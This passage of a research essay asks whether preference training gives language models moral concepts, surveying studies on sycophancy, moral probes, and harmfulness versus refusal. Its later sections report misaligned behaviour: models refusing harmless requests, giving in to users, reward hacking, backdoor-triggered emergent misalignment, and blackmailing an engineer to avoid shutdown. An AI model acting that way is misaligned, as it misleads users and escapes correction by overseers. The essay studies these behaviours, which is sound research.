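Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the increase in the last two tests came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Human approval could still be partly responsible, because developers choose example answers they think are good. But a model may have become sycophantic without learning it from raters' comparisons.

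*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of sycophancy in 13 versions of models from five families. All the base models already gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least certain of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most certain of. In one family this tendency peaked after imitation training, and preference training reduced it.

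Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference training had a much larger effect on OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues had found. They challenged each of the model's correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions in 11 ways. The model gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only about 3 points when users disputed the model's answers to maths and medical questions. But their users' objections escalated to include arguments and citations, and the model was already giving in 60% of the time before preference training.

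The preferences behind this increase did not reward agreement with false claims. When exactly one of two replies endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. In about half of the pairs, the developers had treated a large model's reply as better than a small model's, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users. When Blank and colleagues trained on only these pairs, the rate was 35%, and when they reversed the labels it fell to 0.6%. The model had apparently picked up a tendency of the large model that the individual replies did not visibly show. The labels were consistent with preferring either the better reply or the kind of reply the large model writes, and training taught some of each. Sycophancy on its own is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to track approval.

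### Sycophancy about right and wrong

Most of these tests concern facts or opinions. *ELEPHANT* also includes a moral test, with 1,591 pairs of posts about personal conflicts. In the original post, a Reddit user asks whether he was in the wrong, and readers decided that he was not. The other version retells the conflict from the other person's side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) says that taking both sides requires inconsistent moral judgements. That is usually true, although a retelling may leave out the details that made one person look bad.

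*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave this test to AI personas with different degrees of sycophancy. A strongly sycophantic persona cleared both people in 63% of the pairs, and a milder one in 41%. Prompts created these personas, so the figures do not show how an ordinary chatbot behaves. They do suggest that a prompt can change a model's verdicts without changing its weights, and therefore without changing any moral concept it has learned.

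A sycophantic model may likewise represent a customer's action as wrong but tell him it wasn't. Yao and colleagues found something similar for facts. When the user named a different answer, one released model abandoned all the correct answers it was most certain of, so doubt probably doesn't explain the change. Blank and colleagues also cite research finding that sycophancy and truthfulness correspond to independent directions in a model's activations. If sycophancy is also independent of the concept of wrongness, training may leave that concept intact and add a separate tendency to please.

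The worn coat example offers a way to check. Suppose the chatbot congratulates the customer but tells a shop assistant who describes the same trick that it was dishonest. Its concept of dishonesty has probably survived training, and the fault is in how it treats the person it is talking to. If it also tells the shop assistant that the trick was fine, the answer is hard to explain as flattery, and the raters' mistake may have changed what the chatbot counts as wrong.

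## What moral concepts are there before preference training, and what does the training change?

If a base model can already distinguish wrong actions from other actions, it cannot have learned that distinction from raters, and the creation hypothesis is false for that model. Researchers have looked for moral distinctions in base models' activations and answers. They have also compared base models with their tuned versions, which have gone through imitation training and, usually, preference-based training.

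### Moral directions in base models

When a language model reads a sentence, each layer of its network computes a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If sentences about cruelty tend to lie further along some line through this space than other sentences do, researchers call that line a direction for cruelty. They can then score any new sentence by how far along the line it lies.

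In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in seven base models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, and in the tuned version of each. They took their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category they assembled about 200 short scenarios, and added a control set about breaches of convention. The direction for care, for example, was the average activation for the care scenarios minus the average for contrasting ones. The control set draws on the distinction between moral and conventional breaches that Turiel studied in children. A model that detected only rule-breaking would treat the two alike.

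The researchers then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled with one of the five categories, without giving the models the labels. In every base model and for every category, the moral posts scored differently from the conventional baseline, by between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a moral post would score higher than a conventional item about 55% of the time for the smallest difference and 69% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance. The separation is weak in some cases, and Yu and colleagues report each figure at the layer where it is largest. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, though, because the directions came from tidy scenarios and Reddit posts are messier.

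In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on three base models from the research institute Ai2, using the same five categories plus liberty. Each category had 40 pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one neutral, matched for similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes on 32 pairs and tested them on the other eight. In every category the probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but with only 16 test sentences, a probe with a true accuracy of about 79% might also get them all right.

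Comparing the six directions with one another is more informative. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. If the directions share one component and nothing else, that component accounts for roughly a quarter of each direction's squared length. Reblitz-Richardson built six more directions in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their average similarity was only 0.013.

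The common part might represent a thin concept such as *wrong*, which would have to apply to cruelty, cheating and betrayal alike, but there are other possible explanations. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that it might reflect emotional charge, since moral sentences are often upsetting and the neutral ones are not. The comparison with tense and grammaticality was also a fairly weak test. These have little to do with each other, so we wouldn't expect their directions to overlap, whereas directions for six different sports probably would. And the probes separated moral sentences from neutral ones, not right from wrong, so the common part may only indicate that a sentence has a moral subject.

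Another test used dilemmas that set two moral categories against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain. If a model combines moral notions, the direction for a dilemma between care and authority should lie partly in the plane spanned by the directions for care and authority. On average, the matching pair accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction and mismatched pairs for 4%. This is some evidence that the model combines moral notions, but most of each dilemma's direction came from something else, such as the narrative style of the sentences.

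Ai2 also released snapshots of one of these models from early in pretraining, when the model was learning only to predict text, without feedback from raters. Before the model had any training, the probes were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. They were right 73% of the time after 1,000 training steps and 97% after 5,000.

Raters could still have contributed indirectly. Pock and colleagues point out that text written by language models increasingly ends up in the training data for new ones, so a recent base model may have been trained on many replies from chatbots that raters had already shaped. This cannot be the whole explanation, because *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) found a "moral direction" in BERT, a 2018 model trained mainly on books and Wikipedia. Scores along that direction correlated at 0.78 and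 0.79 with two groups of people's verdicts on actions.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that models only begin to register moral subjects when raters teach them to. They do not favour the connection hypothesis over the case-by-case hypothesis, since both are compatible with the base model having learned a moral concept from text.

### Information that a model does not use

The moral information that a probe finds in a model may have no effect on what the model writes.

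A probe may also succeed by detecting something simpler than the researcher was looking for. In Reblitz-Richardson's models, the probes could already pick out moral sentences at the first layer, where the network has done little more than look up the words, so some of their success probably reflects vocabulary. When a clustering algorithm sorted the activations for moral sentences without being given the researcher's six categories, its groups hardly matched them, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A model can carry the information needed to separate loyalty from fairness without organising its moral knowledge that way.

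Steering experiments test whether the information can affect a model's output by adding a direction to the activations while the model is running. Yu and colleagues did this while their models answered a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category, the score for that category rose roughly in proportion to how much of the direction they added, and fell when they subtracted it. The base models' scores changed too, so the directions can affect a model's answers even before preference training.

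The researchers also broke some of the directions into smaller features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a sum of a few recognisable parts. In one tuned Llama model, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of the 20 combinations they tried, steering with only the ten features closest to a direction moved the questionnaire scores more than steering with the whole direction did.

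Steering shows that a direction can change a model's answers, but not that the model normally relies on it. Adding the direction for care might simply make the model more likely to agree with any sentence that mentions suffering. To test whether the model relies on the direction, researchers could erase the information it carries and check whether moral answers get worse, as they have done for singular and plural subjects. Yu and colleagues also chose the layer for each model by how regularly it responded to steering, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would at an arbitrary layer. Their experiment measured answers to a questionnaire, not decisions such as whether to help with a fraud.

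### Judgements without labels

A base model may also have moral knowledge that it rarely displays, because it continues text rather than answering questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used an existing algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, to try to draw out the moral judgements of four base models without showing them any human verdicts.

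The algorithm labels each claim in a large set as true or false. One such claim might be that someone who fed a neighbour's dog expired meat did something clearly wrong. The algorithm starts by labelling a few claims at random. It then repeatedly tries a label on another claim and adds up the probabilities that the base model assigns to the labels, each given all the other claims and their labels. It keeps the change if the total rises, and occasionally even if the total falls, so that the search does not get stuck. It also removes contradictions, such as labelling both "A is more pleasant than B" and "B is more pleasant than A" as true.

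To see why this might work, suppose that 40 claims have labels that match most people's moral views. These labels help the base model predict the forty-first if it can recognise what those views have in common, but otherwise they look random to it and are little help. Correct moral labels will therefore get a high total only from a model that can already recognise the pattern behind them.

The researchers compared the algorithm's labels with crowdworkers' verdicts. On 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, the labels matched at least 81% of the time for all four models. When the researchers asked the smallest Llama base model about the same claims directly, it did barely better than chance. On commonsense questions from a second collection, ETHICS, the method raised that model's accuracy from 65% to 86% and another's from 67% to 96%. On questions about which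 of two experiences was more pleasant, the same two models reached only 60% with the method.

Alizadeh and colleagues then used 4,000 of these machine-made labels to start training a reward model, which labelled the rest of its own training data. It labelled 71–75% of new claims correctly, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. Reward models normally learn human judgements from human labels, but this one could learn most of them from a base model instead.

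A third test asked whether people of different nationalities, religions, incomes and so on had particular human rights, and counted it as an error when a model denied that a group had a right. When asked directly, the base models made errors 12% of the time and the tuned ones 10%, and the algorithm reduced this to 4%. All the models made fewer errors when the statement was that the group *should* have the right. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned human aspirations. It also suggests that some of the "errors" were accurate reports of how governments treat people, and that the models could to some extent distinguish how people are treated from how they ought to be treated.

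These results are more direct evidence against the creation hypothesis than the probes, because they concern verdicts and not just subject matter, but they are not conclusive. Both collections had been public for some time, so the models may have seen some of the claims and their labels during pretraining. The algorithm rewards any pattern the model can predict, and sorting claims by how nasty they sound would often give the same answers as sorting them by wrongness. Norm Bank also includes questions about manners, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The correct answers are crowdworkers' verdicts, so a model could do well by representing what people commonly condemn, without any notion that people might be mistaken.

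### Can text alone fix what "wrong" means?

Pock and colleagues argue that a model doesn't need a body to learn moral concepts, since they hold that a concept is a set of relations that can be learned from text. Someone might otherwise deny that a base model has the concept *wrong*, even if it sorts actions much as people do, because it has never encountered an action, a victim or a culprit. Pock and colleagues regard values as social objects, which exist because a community discusses, disputes and revises them. Communication favours what people's experiences have in common, whereas one person's bodily experience is particular to her, so they say that lacking a body is "almost required" for a machine meant to understand a whole society's values. They add that language is a better guide to values than behaviour, because people have done many horrible things in the name of what they called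 good.

Pock and colleagues also concede that a base model does not mean things as a person does. A speaker usually has one meaning in mind and intends her listener to recognise it, while a model can carry many conflicting meanings of a word at once. They think this makes the model a better record of a society, which also contains contradictions. But it is a reason to doubt that the model has its own view about what is wrong, rather than a record of other people's views.

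The opposing argument is that words cannot get their meaning only from other words. Somebody who knew no Hungarian and had only a Hungarian dictionary to learn it from could discover which words appear in which definitions, and might even learn to complete definitions correctly, without finding out that one word means "bread" and another "theft". Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. On this view, a base model can link "wrong" to "harm", "harm" to "pain" and "pain" to "scream", but it never links any of these words to the thing it stands for.

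Pock and colleagues consider the related charge that any meaning in a model's output comes from us as its readers. They reply that we also have to attribute meaning to other people's words, and that refusing to do so would leave each of us alone in the world. This reply is not very convincing, because other people have bodies and childhoods like our own, which gives us a reason to think their words are about the same things as ours. That reason does not apply to a language model.

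A stronger reply is that a speaker can inherit a word's reference from other people. A woman who has never left Norfolk can talk about Mount Everest because the people who taught her the name were connected to the mountain, directly or through others. The people who wrote about cruelty and betrayal knew those things at first hand, so a model might borrow the reference of their words. But the woman has also climbed stairs and seen hills, which gives her experience to build on that a base model lacks.

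The experiments do not settle this dispute, because both sides expect text to contain the patterns that the probes find. But the argument about grounding does not support the creation hypothesis either. If millions of descriptions of cruelty cannot make a model's word "wrong" refer to wrongness, it is hard to see how a number attached to a reply could. A score is at least a real person's reaction to something the model produced, so it might make a first link between the model's words and the world, but it does not indicate which word should be linked.

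### How tuning changes moral representations

Yu and colleagues did not find the pattern expected if tuning created moral concepts, in which the separation between moral and conventional material would be near zero in base models and much higher in tuned ones. Tuning increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in the smaller Llama model, and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral. It reduced the separation for all five categories in the smallest Qwen model, by 0.09 to 0.34, and changed no category by more than 0.14 in the larger Llama model. The researchers conclude that tuning selectively alters what models learned in pretraining. They made these comparisons at whichever layer was best in the base model, so part of any reduction could be due to information moving to another layer.

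The two Llama models changed most in how often their moral directions pointed the wrong way, so that moral posts scored below the conventional baseline. Tuning cut the share of layers where this happened from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger one. Tuning seems at most to have made an existing distinction more consistent. A defender of the creation hypothesis could object that a distinction which reverses in a third of the layers is not yet much of a concept, but the smaller Llama base model already separated moral from conventional material at its best layers, and the other families showed much weaker effects or none.

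Steering experiments give the connection hypothesis only mixed support. If tuning ties a moral concept to a model's output, the same push along a moral direction should change a tuned model's answers more than a base model's. Tuning did increase the response to steering in the smaller Llama model, from 0.41 to 1.42 on the researchers' scale, and in Mistral, from 0.13 to 2.62. But it made the response two to four times weaker in all four Qwen models. Perhaps tuning fixed the Qwen models' answers to moral questionnaires so firmly that steering had less effect, but this is a guess.

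In the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues, much of the Llama models' moral knowledge was apparently there before tuning, and tuning made it easier to get at with direct questions. When asked directly about Norm Bank's claims, the tuned models did about 8 percentage points better than the base models. That gain alone could mean that tuning had added moral knowledge, but the coherence algorithm got more correct answers from the base models than direct questions got from the tuned ones, even when the researchers also showed the tuned models many examples with human labels.

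None of these comparisons isolates preference-based training, because a difference between a tuned model and its base model could also come from imitation training.

### Harmfulness and refusal

To test whether a model's trained refusals depend on a moral concept, researchers have to find the concept and the refusal separately inside the same model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for harmfulness in tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

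In a chat model, a few special markers follow the user's request to signal the start of the model's turn. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last word of the request and at the last marker, just before the reply begins. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for each of the model's mistakes, which were harmless requests it refused and harmful ones it accepted.

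At the end of the request, the mistakes mostly fell on the side that matched their real harmfulness. At the last marker they fell on the side that matched what the model was about to do. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to kill the lights in a bedroom may represent the request as harmless and still be about to refuse it. The researchers also turned the first measurement into a classifier, which gave the correct verdict on these mistakes at the following rates:

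| Model | Harmless requests it refused | Harmful requests it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The first column is good evidence that these models sometimes refuse requests that they represent as harmless. The second column is weaker evidence that they sometimes help with requests that they represent as harmful. When Llama 3 and Qwen2 went along with a harmful request, the classifier missed the harm more than 40% of the time, so in many of these cases the model may not have recognised the harm.

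Zhao and colleagues next derived a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at the most effective layer, and the refusal direction did so 100% of the time. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much smaller effect than the refusal direction.

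Both directions can produce refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. The correct answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if this direction makes the model treat the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so the two directions affect the model differently.

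For harm, this supports the connection hypothesis fairly well, at least in Llama 3. The model has a state that tracks whether a request is harmful, the state affects its answers to a question about harm, and strengthening the state makes the model refuse. Its refusals of harmless requests fit the case-by-case hypothesis better, because they seem to be triggered by something like the word "kill". One model can therefore refuse in both ways. The shop's chatbot would do so if it declined to forge a reference because that would deceive somebody, but also declined to discuss forged steel because of the word "forged".

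Zhao and colleagues tested no base models, so their experiment cannot show where the representation of harm came from. *Harmful* is also a more descriptive concept than *wrong*. The researchers found that the harmfulness direction varied with the type of risk, while the refusal direction stayed much the same. This looks more like several notions of harm leading to refusal than like a single notion of wrongness.

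### When a model's stances change

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied the stages of tuning separately. They trained Llama and Qwen base models and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92%.

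Imitation training changed the models' stances early and sometimes by a lot, and the resulting stance depended on which examples the developers chose. When a small Llama model learned from real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model learned instead from artificial instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

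Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference training, using a popular public set of comparisons. On abortion, immigration and climate change, 21 of the 27 changes they report were 13 points or less. They call the effect minimal, which seems too strong, because one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points. SimPO does not compare the model with its starting point, so it does not penalise drift. Even so, the changes were generally smaller than the largest ones from imitation training, much as Yang and colleagues found for flattery in personal advice.

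The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected replies expressed almost the same mix of stances, so the choices between them contained little information about which stance to take. When Bhatia and colleagues made an artificial set of comparisons in which the two replies differed clearly in their values, preference training did change the models' stances, in ways that depended on the training method. The small effect of ordinary comparisons is therefore due to the data, and does not show that preference training cannot change a model's values.

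However, a stance on immigration is an attitude, and it can change while a person's idea of what is fair or cruel stays the same. These results fit the connection and case-by-case hypotheses equally well and do not support the creation hypothesis. To distinguish between the first two, researchers could check whether a shift on immigration also changes a model's answers about the treatment of foreign workers when none of the training comparisons mentioned them.

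## Does training on particular cases carry over to new ones?

The main behavioural evidence about what a model has learned is how it acts in situations that its training left out. If its behaviour changes only in the kind of case it was trained on, that suggests a shift in attitude to that kind of action. But even a change that carries over to new cases need not involve a moral concept. For example, a shop's chatbot trained not to make false promises about parcels might become reluctant to discuss parcels at all. A moral concept is a likely explanation only if the change extends to morally similar cases, such as forging references, and not to cases that merely share a topic, such as giving honest news about deliveries.

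Few of the relevant experiments trained models on raters' preferences. Most trained them to imitate example answers, and some used rewards from a formula or an automatic test. All these methods change a network's weights, so the experiments can show how a network applies a lesson to new cases, but the same lesson taught through preference comparisons might carry over to more or fewer cases.

### Moral rewards in a simple game

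Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, with rewards for how it played the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Typically, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more in that round whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

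The researchers wrote the moral rewards as formulas instead of having raters compare replies. One formula penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. A utilitarian formula rewarded it with the sum of both players' points. The trained models then played four other games with different payoffs.

The rule against defecting on a cooperator carried over to all four. This is real transfer, but it does not prove that the model was responding to the other player's behaviour, because a model that always cooperated would also follow the rule.

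The utilitarian model learned to cooperate every time, and it kept cooperating even where this lowered the players' total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the total from 4 to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 4 if the other player defects. Every reward in training therefore fitted "cooperate" and "do what is best for both players" equally well, and the model learned the simpler rule. Swapping the words that stood for the two actions also changed how the models behaved, so they had apparently learned, in part, to produce a particular word.

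### From moral opinions to refusals

People who come to believe that something is wrong will often refuse to help with it, even if nobody has told them to refuse. In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training* (2025), 1a3orn, a writer on the discussion site LessWrong, tested whether a language model would do the same. 1a3orn trained a base model to imitate example answers, without using preferences or rewards.

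1a3orn used Catholic teaching because ordinary chatbots do not enforce it. If the model had instead been taught that murder is wrong, a later refusal to help with one might not have come from that training. Recent pretraining text includes conversations with chatbots that refuse such requests, and a base model may copy those refusals as soon as it starts to act as a chatbot. Of the 6,000 training examples, 45% answered ordinary factual questions, and another 45% answered questions about religion, ethics and related subjects as a Catholic would, without refusing anything. The remaining 10% were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, such as a question that made no sense or needed up-to-date information.

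The trained model refused 80% of about 40 requests that conflicted with Catholic ethics, such as one for help with an essay on how contraception has improved the world. It refused only 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to Catholicism. One of these was a request for replies to common arguments against communism, and 1a3orn had forgotten that the Church has teachings against communism.

When 1a3orn left the non-moral refusals out of the training data, the model refused only 17% of the objectionable requests and deflected or half-answered another 17%. Asked for three reasons why abortion is good, it replied that abortion is not good and then listed the reasons people give. The model had kept its opinion but rarely acted on it, because it had seen no examples of refusing anything. The connection hypothesis roughly predicts this, since a moral view and a way of acting on it seem to be separate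 things that training can join.

1a3orn calls the results preliminary. The 80% figure depends on one short list of questions and on another language model's judgement of what counts as a refusal. The transfer is also limited. The training examples had already condemned abortion, so the model's refusal to argue for it shows a judgement carrying over from what the model says to what it does, but not from one wrong to a very different one.

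### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

Bad conduct learned on one task can spread to unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer requests for programming help with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary, OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. It said that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

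Insecure code and violent advice share hardly any vocabulary, but both can harm the person who asked for help. The training therefore seems to have carried over to new cases through their moral similarity, though it made the model's behaviour more harmful.

A control experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on the same work, makes this reading more plausible. The researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to produce the same flawed code, but the broader misalignment did not appear. A referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File* makes the same point about users who deliberately ask for insecure code. As with the novelist who wants a scene with a lying shopkeeper, giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it deceives nobody. No label or score in the training data marked one version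 as wrong and the other as harmless, so the model must already have been able to tell them apart.

Later experiments make the effect look less consistent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among the largest. In Dickson's study of open models, well under 1% of answers were misaligned, but this was about ten times the rate before training. Dickson also found that the teaching version caused some misalignment, though less than the deceptive version. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, the two versions could not be told apart by their judged rates of misalignment. The user's purpose probably matters, but removing the deception does not always remove the whole effect.

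Anthropic described a related pattern in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task. For example, a model might make a broken program appear to pass its tests. The models learned to do this through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which were scored automatically instead of by raters. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in situations unrelated to coding. When the instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but their behaviour in other situations worsened much less.

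In both studies, the trained act stayed the same while its moral significance changed. A reward for passing a test is the same number whether the model is cheating or following an unusual instruction. Only the wording of the prompt differed, and this could affect the outcome only if the model could understand it. That supports the connection hypothesis over the creation hypothesis for this training. But GPT-4o had already been through preference training, so the insecure code experiment cannot show where it first learned the moral difference.

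Another possible explanation is that reframing only makes the bad behaviour depend on the new frame. If a model has only cheated after reading that cheating was fine, a test without that sentence may not elicit the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers of this kind. The original researchers also showed this was possible by training models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger was present. The models became misaligned, but seemed normal to anyone who did not know the trigger. To test this explanation for the teaching control, researchers could ask the model unrelated questions framed as part of a computer security class.

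### When the lesson stays narrow

Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, changed moral judgements one at a time, mostly in GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. In one example, they changed the model's description of cheating on an exam from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They compared three techniques for editing single facts with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. None of the five methods uses preferences.

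The most successful method was LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.86 for carrying the new judgement over to rewordings of the action, such as "bending the rules during an exam", and 0.93 for rewordings of the verb. ROME, an editing technique that alters an association stored in one layer, scored 0.79 when only the verb was reworded but 0.27 when the action was, so it had attached the new judgement largely to particular words.

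The edits hardly affected the model's judgements of similar but distinct actions. With LoRA, the relevant probabilities moved by an average of 0.0009, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. The case-by-case hypothesis predicts this, because somebody who came to admire cheating in exams would presumably reconsider copying homework too. However, the researchers had chosen neighbouring actions to which the old judgement should still apply, so they counted a lack of change as success. A large relative change would also look tiny on this measure if the word they tracked was improbable to begin with. Ripa and Davies call their test of side effects limited. Some of the edits also did not reverse a moral verdict, such as one that changed the benefit of funding wildlife conservation from protecting biodiversity to protecting tourism.

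Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that supervised training on moral judgements helps with a new case mainly when the training included a similar one. They call this the "pragmatic dilemma". Language models learn which words occur in similar contexts, but morally similar actions may be described in very different words. In one of their datasets, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking weed both count as subverting authority.

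In one test of whether moral training carries over to new cases, the older model BERT was trained on between 1,000 and 210,000 examples to sort situations into two moral categories. Adding examples did not improve its accuracy on new situations in one dataset and barely improved it in the other. When BERT was trained to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews, its accuracy kept rising towards 100% as examples were added. Film reviews are an easy comparison, since words such as "dull" and "delightful" indicate the answer. Deciding which moral category a situation belongs to is also harder than deciding whether somebody acted badly.

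Liu and colleagues also trained two larger models, Mistral and Llama 3, to imitate human verdicts. For each new situation, they compared training situations that the model represented as similar with ones it represented as less similar. In at least 97% of cases, the model gave higher probability to the verdicts from the similar ones. They take this as evidence that the models rely on resemblance in meaning, not on moral understanding. But a person who understands morality also gives similar verdicts on similar cases, so this interpretation depends on what kind of similarity the model uses. Liu and colleagues checked whether the most helpful training situations belonged to the same moral category as the new one, and found that the more successful training methods mostly did not increase this overlap. But even in the film reviews, which are an easy task for models, only about half of the most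 helpful examples had the right label, so the check is weak evidence about whether a model has the relevant concept.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that preference training strengthens shallow dispositions to respond in certain ways and does not give models a capacity to reason about norms. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict. Attackers exploit the conflicts by writing prompts that make refusing a harmful request look unhelpful. Millière says people resist similar manipulation better because they can stop and think about which norm matters more in the circumstances, whereas models have no comparable way to settle the conflict.

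This fits the case-by-case hypothesis well, but it does not refute the connection hypothesis. A clerk may know what fraud is and still fail to recognise it when a fraudster pressures them into breaking a rule. A model could likewise have the concept *harmful* but apply it unreliably, or give it too little weight against the aim of being helpful. Millière's argument counts more strongly against the idea that preference training gives models a full grasp of *wrong*, since a person who has that concept should be able to use it to weigh competing considerations.

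What a model learns from preference training can fail to carry over to a new setting, as Anthropic found with Claude 4. The company's chat-based RLHF had worked well enough while people mostly used its models for conversation. It did not carry over reliably to tests in which the model worked as an agent, using tools such as email, and could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In a later experiment, Anthropic added more varied instructions and descriptions of unneeded tools to its chat-based reinforcement learning tasks. The users' requests stayed the same, yet conduct on the agent tests improved faster than with the plain versions. Part of what the model first learned had apparently depended on the conversation looking like an ordinary chat, which has no bearing on whether blackmail is wrong.

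### A moral notion or a type of character?

A model could also carry its training over to new cases by inferring what sort of character it is meant to play. To predict the next word of a text, a base model has to pick up clues about the writer, and it learns which traits tend to go together. If the training examples show an assistant who gives people dangerous code without telling them, the model may infer that the assistant is malicious and then write what a malicious character would say about enslaving humanity, without having to judge any of this wrong.

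Kaj Sotala suggests something like this in a comment on 1a3orn's post, quoting an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to the essay, an AI trained to show one trait simulates a character who would have that trait, including the character's other traits. Training a model to be helpful might therefore make it friendlier to Christianity, if its training text stereotypes Christians as helpful. The essay offers this as a conjecture, but it suggests a useful test, since liking Christianity does not follow from any moral principle about being helpful. If morally irrelevant traits spread as readily as morally relevant ones, the model has probably learned to simulate a character.

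Anthropic has found some evidence that character matters. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to misbehave in one of the company's fictional tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The company suspects that the model then drew on expectations about AIs from its pretraining text, including science fiction. It tried to change these expectations by training a model to predict stories in which AIs behave well. The stories did not concern blackmail, but after the model was trained on them and on documents about Claude's constitution, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. However, better expectations may not protect a model from the effects of later training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a study by Tice and colleagues that compared four models with different pretraining data. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning,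 including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

1a3orn's experiment is open to both interpretations. The trained model may have reasoned from Catholic principles, or it may have combined two familiar characters, the devout Catholic and the assistant who sometimes refuses requests. When 1a3orn repeated the experiment with an invented religion, the model again began to refuse requests that went against the religion's teachings. It could not have copied the behaviour of that religion's followers, because no base model can have read about them. But it could have applied the new doctrines to a very common character, the believer who will not do what her faith forbids.

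These explanations compete less than they seem to. To play a villain convincingly in new situations, a model has to distinguish villainous actions from others, including actions that aren't on any list of things villains do. If it does this by recognising deceit, harm and broken promises, it is using moral concepts to play the part. If it relies on stereotypes, it should make characteristic mistakes, such as dressing its villain in black but overlooking an unusual way to betray a friend. A focus on character is also consistent with Hume's view that we approve of actions mainly as signs of a person's character.

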